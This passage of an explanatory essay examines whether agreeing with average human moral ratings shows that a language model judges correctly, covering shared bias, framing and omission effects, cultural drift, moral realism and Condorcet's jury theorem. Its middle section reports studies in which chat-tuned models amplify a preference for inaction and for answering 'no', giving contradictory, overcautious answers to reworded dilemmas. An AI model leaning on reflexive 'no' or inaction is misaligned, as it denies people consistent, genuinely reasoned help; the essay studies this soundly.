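| 1 above the mean | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| At the mean | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 below the mean | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If the population mean is 1 above the standard, a model that answers 1 below the mean is exactly right, and a model that answers 1 above it is further off than the average person. The usual test gives both models the same score because it measures only their distance from the mean.

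Over many items, the additional term becomes twice the average of B × d. If the model's departures from the mean are unrelated to people's shared biases, positive and negative products cancel, and the condition is again that the average of d² is below σ². A model with less error than the average person when measured against the mean would then also have less error when measured against the truth, whatever the truth is, although by a smaller proportion. If d² is 1, σ² is 2 and B² is 9, the model's error is 50% lower against the mean but only 9% lower against the truth (10 compared with 11).

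A model that exaggerates people's shared biases can do worse than the average person. Suppose d is always half of B, so that a population bias of 2 becomes a bias of 3 in the model. The model's squared error is then 2.25B², which is larger than the average person's when B² exceeds 0.8σ². A model that undid half of each shared bias would have a squared error of 0.25B², which is always smaller than the average person's.

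On the everyday-norms scores, GPT-4.5 could still do better than the average participant even if people shared a fairly large bias. Its answers were typically about 0.8 points from the population means, and σ² was about 4.1. Even if all of its errors lined up with people's biases as closely as possible, the average participant would do better only if those biases were typically larger than about 2.2 points on the ten-point scale. That would be a large bias for a question about eating on a bus, but perhaps not for one on which a whole society is badly mistaken.

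### Two descriptions of the same choice

Comparing responses to two descriptions of the same choice can reveal part of B, which ratings of one item can't do. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of participants preferred the certain option. Another group was offered the same outcomes described as deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22% preferred the certain option.

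If two descriptions have the same correct answer but their average ratings differ by g, then their shared biases must also differ by g. The average of the two squared biases is therefore at least

g²/4

and equals it only if the truth lies exactly halfway between the two averages. If one wording gets an average of 6 and the other gets 4, for example, the biases could be +1 and −1, or 0 and −2, or +6 and +4. The comparison gives a minimum for the shared bias but no maximum.

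*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in which the wording emphasised either good or bad outcomes. In experiments that showed the two wordings to different people, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' preference for publishing positive results. With these figures, the formula gives a minimum squared bias of roughly 1% to 6% of the individual variance σ².

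Researchers disagree about how much this small amount matters. The philosopher Joshua May argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) criticised his estimates and replied that effects of that size would still be a problem. Some critics also doubt that the two wordings are equivalent. A participant who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" is not choosing between the same outcomes as one who reads that 400 will die.

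Even if May is right about framing, his argument wouldn't show that shared bias is small overall. If people gave too little weight to the suffering of animals, they would presumably do so under both wordings, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the bias. McDonald and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own field, arguing that psychology can show that a way of forming moral judgments is unreliable, but not that it is reliable.

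The way people are asked to respond can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that people relied more on a treatment's effectiveness when they matched two treatments numerically, and more on patients' suffering when they chose between treatments or rated them. The same individuals reversed their judgments from one task to another. An answer key made of ratings therefore includes whatever weighting the rating task encourages, however many people contribute to it.

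### Harm by action and harm by inaction

People also tend to judge harm more leniently if it results from doing nothing. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants judged omissions clearly less wrong than actions for 11 of 12 kinds of violation. For euthanasia, they recommended an average of 15 months in prison if it was done by action and 10 months if by omission. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, put the overall difference at 0.45 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs of publication bias.

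Psychologists call this *omission bias*, but whether it is a bias is a moral question. Many philosophers think killing is worse than letting someone die. If they are right, the correct answers for acts and omissions differ too, and the formula for two descriptions of one choice doesn't apply. The experiments show a shared tendency, which counts towards B only if the distinction between acts and omissions is irrelevant.

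A stricter test keeps the outcomes the same and changes only the default. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a deer that a driver has badly injured. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if the driver asks. In the other, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A driver who wants the deer's suffering to end should speak up in the first version and stay silent in the second. Staying silent in both leads to opposite outcomes for the deer, so it indicates a preference for not getting involved.

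### Whether models exaggerate what people share

The sign of 2Bd depends on whether models reduce people's shared tendencies or exaggerate them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested this in four studies:

| Study | People | Material | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 22 dilemmas | Stronger preference for inaction than people's in moral dilemmas |
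| 2 | 474 | Moral dilemmas with varied wording | Same preference, and most models also favoured answering "no" |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit | Both biases again |
| 4 | – | Models with and without fine-tuning | Both biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbots |

Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the 22 dilemmas in the first study were moral ones, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, and on these the models were more altruistic than people.

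A preference for answering "no" differs from a preference for inaction. Someone with an unpleasant but useful job could be asked "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?", and saying no to both would be a contradiction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that this kind of rewording changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the answers of four language models by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

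If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the g²/4 formula gives a squared bias of at least 0.03 for the models' gap of 33.7 points and at least 0.0005 for people's gap of 4.6 points. The models' preference for "no" is therefore much stronger. But on a question that divides people evenly, σ² is 0.25, so a squared bias of 0.03 wouldn't by itself make the models worse than the average individual. Since people hardly have this bias, most of it is the models' own error, which adds to d² and contributes little to 2Bd.

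The preference for inaction is more worrying in this respect, because people have it too. In the first study's moral dilemmas, the models leaned further than people in the same direction, so B and d have the same sign if the lean is a mistake. On questions about helping others, however, people had little preference for inaction that the models could have amplified. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

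The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the version trained only to predict text and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments showed neither. Dolan quotes Maier's conclusion that efforts to make the models behave well as chatbots introduced the biases. This may happen because people who rate a chatbot's answers during development usually see only one version of a question. A cautious "no" can look sensible each time, so raters may not notice that the answers contradict each other.

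Lee and colleagues later tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios like the one with the deer. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small Gemma model. In each of three model families, the larger model did this less often. For Llama, the rate fell from 49% to 11%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite inconsistency in 23% of pairs, choosing to act in both versions.

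These rates don't show whether models amplify a human tendency, because the study had no human participants. The study also selected scenarios on which AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed. The models were inconsistent less often on scenarios drawn at random (17% on average, compared with 30%). "No" always meant inaction, so the rates mix a preference for inaction with the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues measured separately.

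Some of the models' apparent moral biases may come from the format of the test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Most of the models in these studies are several generations old, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their exact size.

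### Matching the mean in one version only

A model can match people's average on one version of a dilemma and differ from it on another. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as smuggling a medicine. They made the benefits explicit, described the victim's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative or friend.

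In a survey of 132 people, participants became more willing to break the rule when a dilemma was changed to include a personal relationship (by an average of 12 percentage points), vivid suffering (11 points) or explicit benefits (8 points). Most of the 22 models shifted by 5 to 15 points in the same direction, but they typically reacted most to explicit benefits. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the kind of detail. These correlations are rough because the human comparison used just 20 scenarios.

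Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Many people think parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and if they are right, the correct answer changes with the relationship. A shift caused by a more vivid description of the same suffering is harder to defend. The average ratings include both kinds of shift and can't show which is a mistake.

### Whose average, and when

The population mean also depends on which population is sampled. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. People mostly agreed across societies on which behaviours suit which situations, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies.

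The remaining differences followed a pattern in which societies that put more weight on care and liberty, relative to loyalty, authority and purity, were more permissive overall. The fitted relationship implies a gap in permissiveness of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale between Ethiopia, where this relative weight was lowest, and Sweden, where it was highest. These were convenience samples with an average age of 27, and more than half of the participants were students, so the country averages describe young and relatively educated people better than whole nations.

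The survey also repeated questions from about twenty years earlier. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies in the main comparison, by an average of 0.56 points, while flirting became less acceptable by 0.34 points. Most changes were small, but their pattern was very similar across societies.

A model that scored perfectly on the averages from 2003 would therefore lose points today with the same answers. For etiquette this seems right, because the correct way to behave at a party probably changes when customs do. But if the correct answer to a moral question has stayed the same while the average moved, the population had a shared bias in at least one of the two periods.

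Even within one country, a model may be closer to some groups' averages than to others'. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models' answers with those of 100 Americans, who labelled 400 rules of thumb by how many people they thought would agree with each. Each rule had 50 labels, and the comparison used each group's most common answer. All 11 models were closest to a group under 40, and eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000. The other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to the lowest income group, so the link with affluence is weaker than the link with age.

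Group size could explain part of this. The most common answer among five people varies more by chance than the most common answer among thirty, so models may appear closer to a larger group even if they reflect every group's views equally well.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found the opposite for age. They asked 26 models and about 250 people for reasonable quantities in 25 legal situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers were closer to those of people aged 45 or over, and also to those of men, white people and graduates, but the differences were small, between 0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations. Since the two studies used different questions, models and measures, they give little reason to think that models' answers are generally closer to those of the young or the old.

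Some gaps between the models and people as a whole were much larger. People's median answer for how long the government can reasonably detain an immigrant before removal was 10 days, while the models' median was 90 days. The models' answers also allowed longer police stops, longer waits for trial and longer bans on working for a competitor. Patel and colleagues describe the models' answers as more favourable to governments and companies than people's.

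The 90 days might simply come from US immigration law, which sets a 90-day period for removing a person after a final order. If so, the models' answer is 80 days from the human median but correct by the standard of the statute. Someone who thinks the statute is unjust would say the models are further from the truth than people are. The same tracking error can therefore be an improvement or a mistake, depending on the standard.

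### What could count as a correct answer

*Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, T exists, B can be of any size, and a society that overwhelmingly approves of slavery is wrong. T is hard to find because realists disagree about which moral theory is correct. Lee and colleagues had a model answer dilemmas in the roles of five theories, including utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties. In 218 of 657 scenarios, at least two of the roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The researchers had deliberately started from ambiguous dilemmas, but people would most want an external standard in such cases.

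Another possible standard is what people would judge after careful reflection, with the relevant facts, both wordings of the question and the best arguments in front of them. John Rawls described a related ideal, *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. People who doubt that there are moral facts can accept this standard too. Framing effects count as errors under it, at least where people who saw that the two wordings were equivalent would want to answer both the same way.

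Researchers could partly measure this standard by comparing people's average ratings before and after reflection and treating the difference as an estimate of B. But they would have to decide how much reflection is enough and which arguments to present. Reflection might also leave careful people further apart, as some of the stable disagreements described earlier suggest. There would then be no single T, and the error formulas would need a separate target for each person.

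A third view takes the idea that seemed natural for everyday norms, that there is no standard beyond what a community accepts, and applies it to all of morality. B is then zero, and a lower error against the average means better judgment. But this view implies that the first person to object to an accepted cruelty was mistaken until enough others agreed. Its defenders must also say which community counts, and which wording to use when two wordings produce different averages.

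Courts face this choice when they decide what counts as "reasonable" care. Patel and colleagues explain that legal scholars disagree about whether the term means what people typically do or what they ought to do. A shop's duty to clean up a spill, for example, could depend on how long most shops take or on how long they should take. In an earlier survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, people's estimates of a reasonable amount tended to fall between their estimates of the average and the ideal. If people's judgments include an ideal, the average of those judgments reflects more than custom, but it doesn't show whether their ideal is right.

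### Condorcet's case for majorities

The best-known argument for trusting a crowd goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently has a probability p of choosing it. For three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

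With p = 0.6, the majority of three voters is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, compared with 0.6 for one voter. By *Condorcet's jury theorem*, as the number of voters grows, this probability approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half.

| Probability that each voter is right | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
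| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Majority voting makes a stronger case for crowds than the formula for averages might suggest. A majority can be right even when B isn't zero, because people's judgments only need to fall on the correct side more often than not. If the correct rating for some act is 2 out of 9 and people's ratings cluster around 3, the average is off by a point, but a vote on whether the act is wrong would still be correct. Most moral questions in daily life may well be like this.

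Condorcet's jury theorem requires a correct answer, so people who reject every external standard can't use it. It also requires independent votes. If 101 voters each copy one of three opinion leaders with roughly equal followings, the majority is only as reliable as a majority vote of those three leaders. Language models would make a poor jury for the same reason, to the extent that their errors are correlated.

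The requirement that voters be right more often than not is the hardest to check. The disease problem shows that it sometimes fails. Under one wording, 72% of people chose the certain option over the gamble, and under the other, 22% did. If the wordings are equivalent and one option really is better, most people were wrong under one of the wordings, whichever option that is. A larger jury would have been more likely to reach the wrong verdict under that wording.

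A majority can be consistently wrong on some questions even if people are right more often than not on average across questions. Suppose that 70% of people are right on four questions out of five, but a widespread prejudice leaves only 30% right on the fifth. The average person is right 62% of the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on the first four questions and almost always wrong on the fifth, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding voters can't improve on that. The vote splits 70 to 30 on all five questions, so nobody can tell from the votes alone which one the majority gets wrong.
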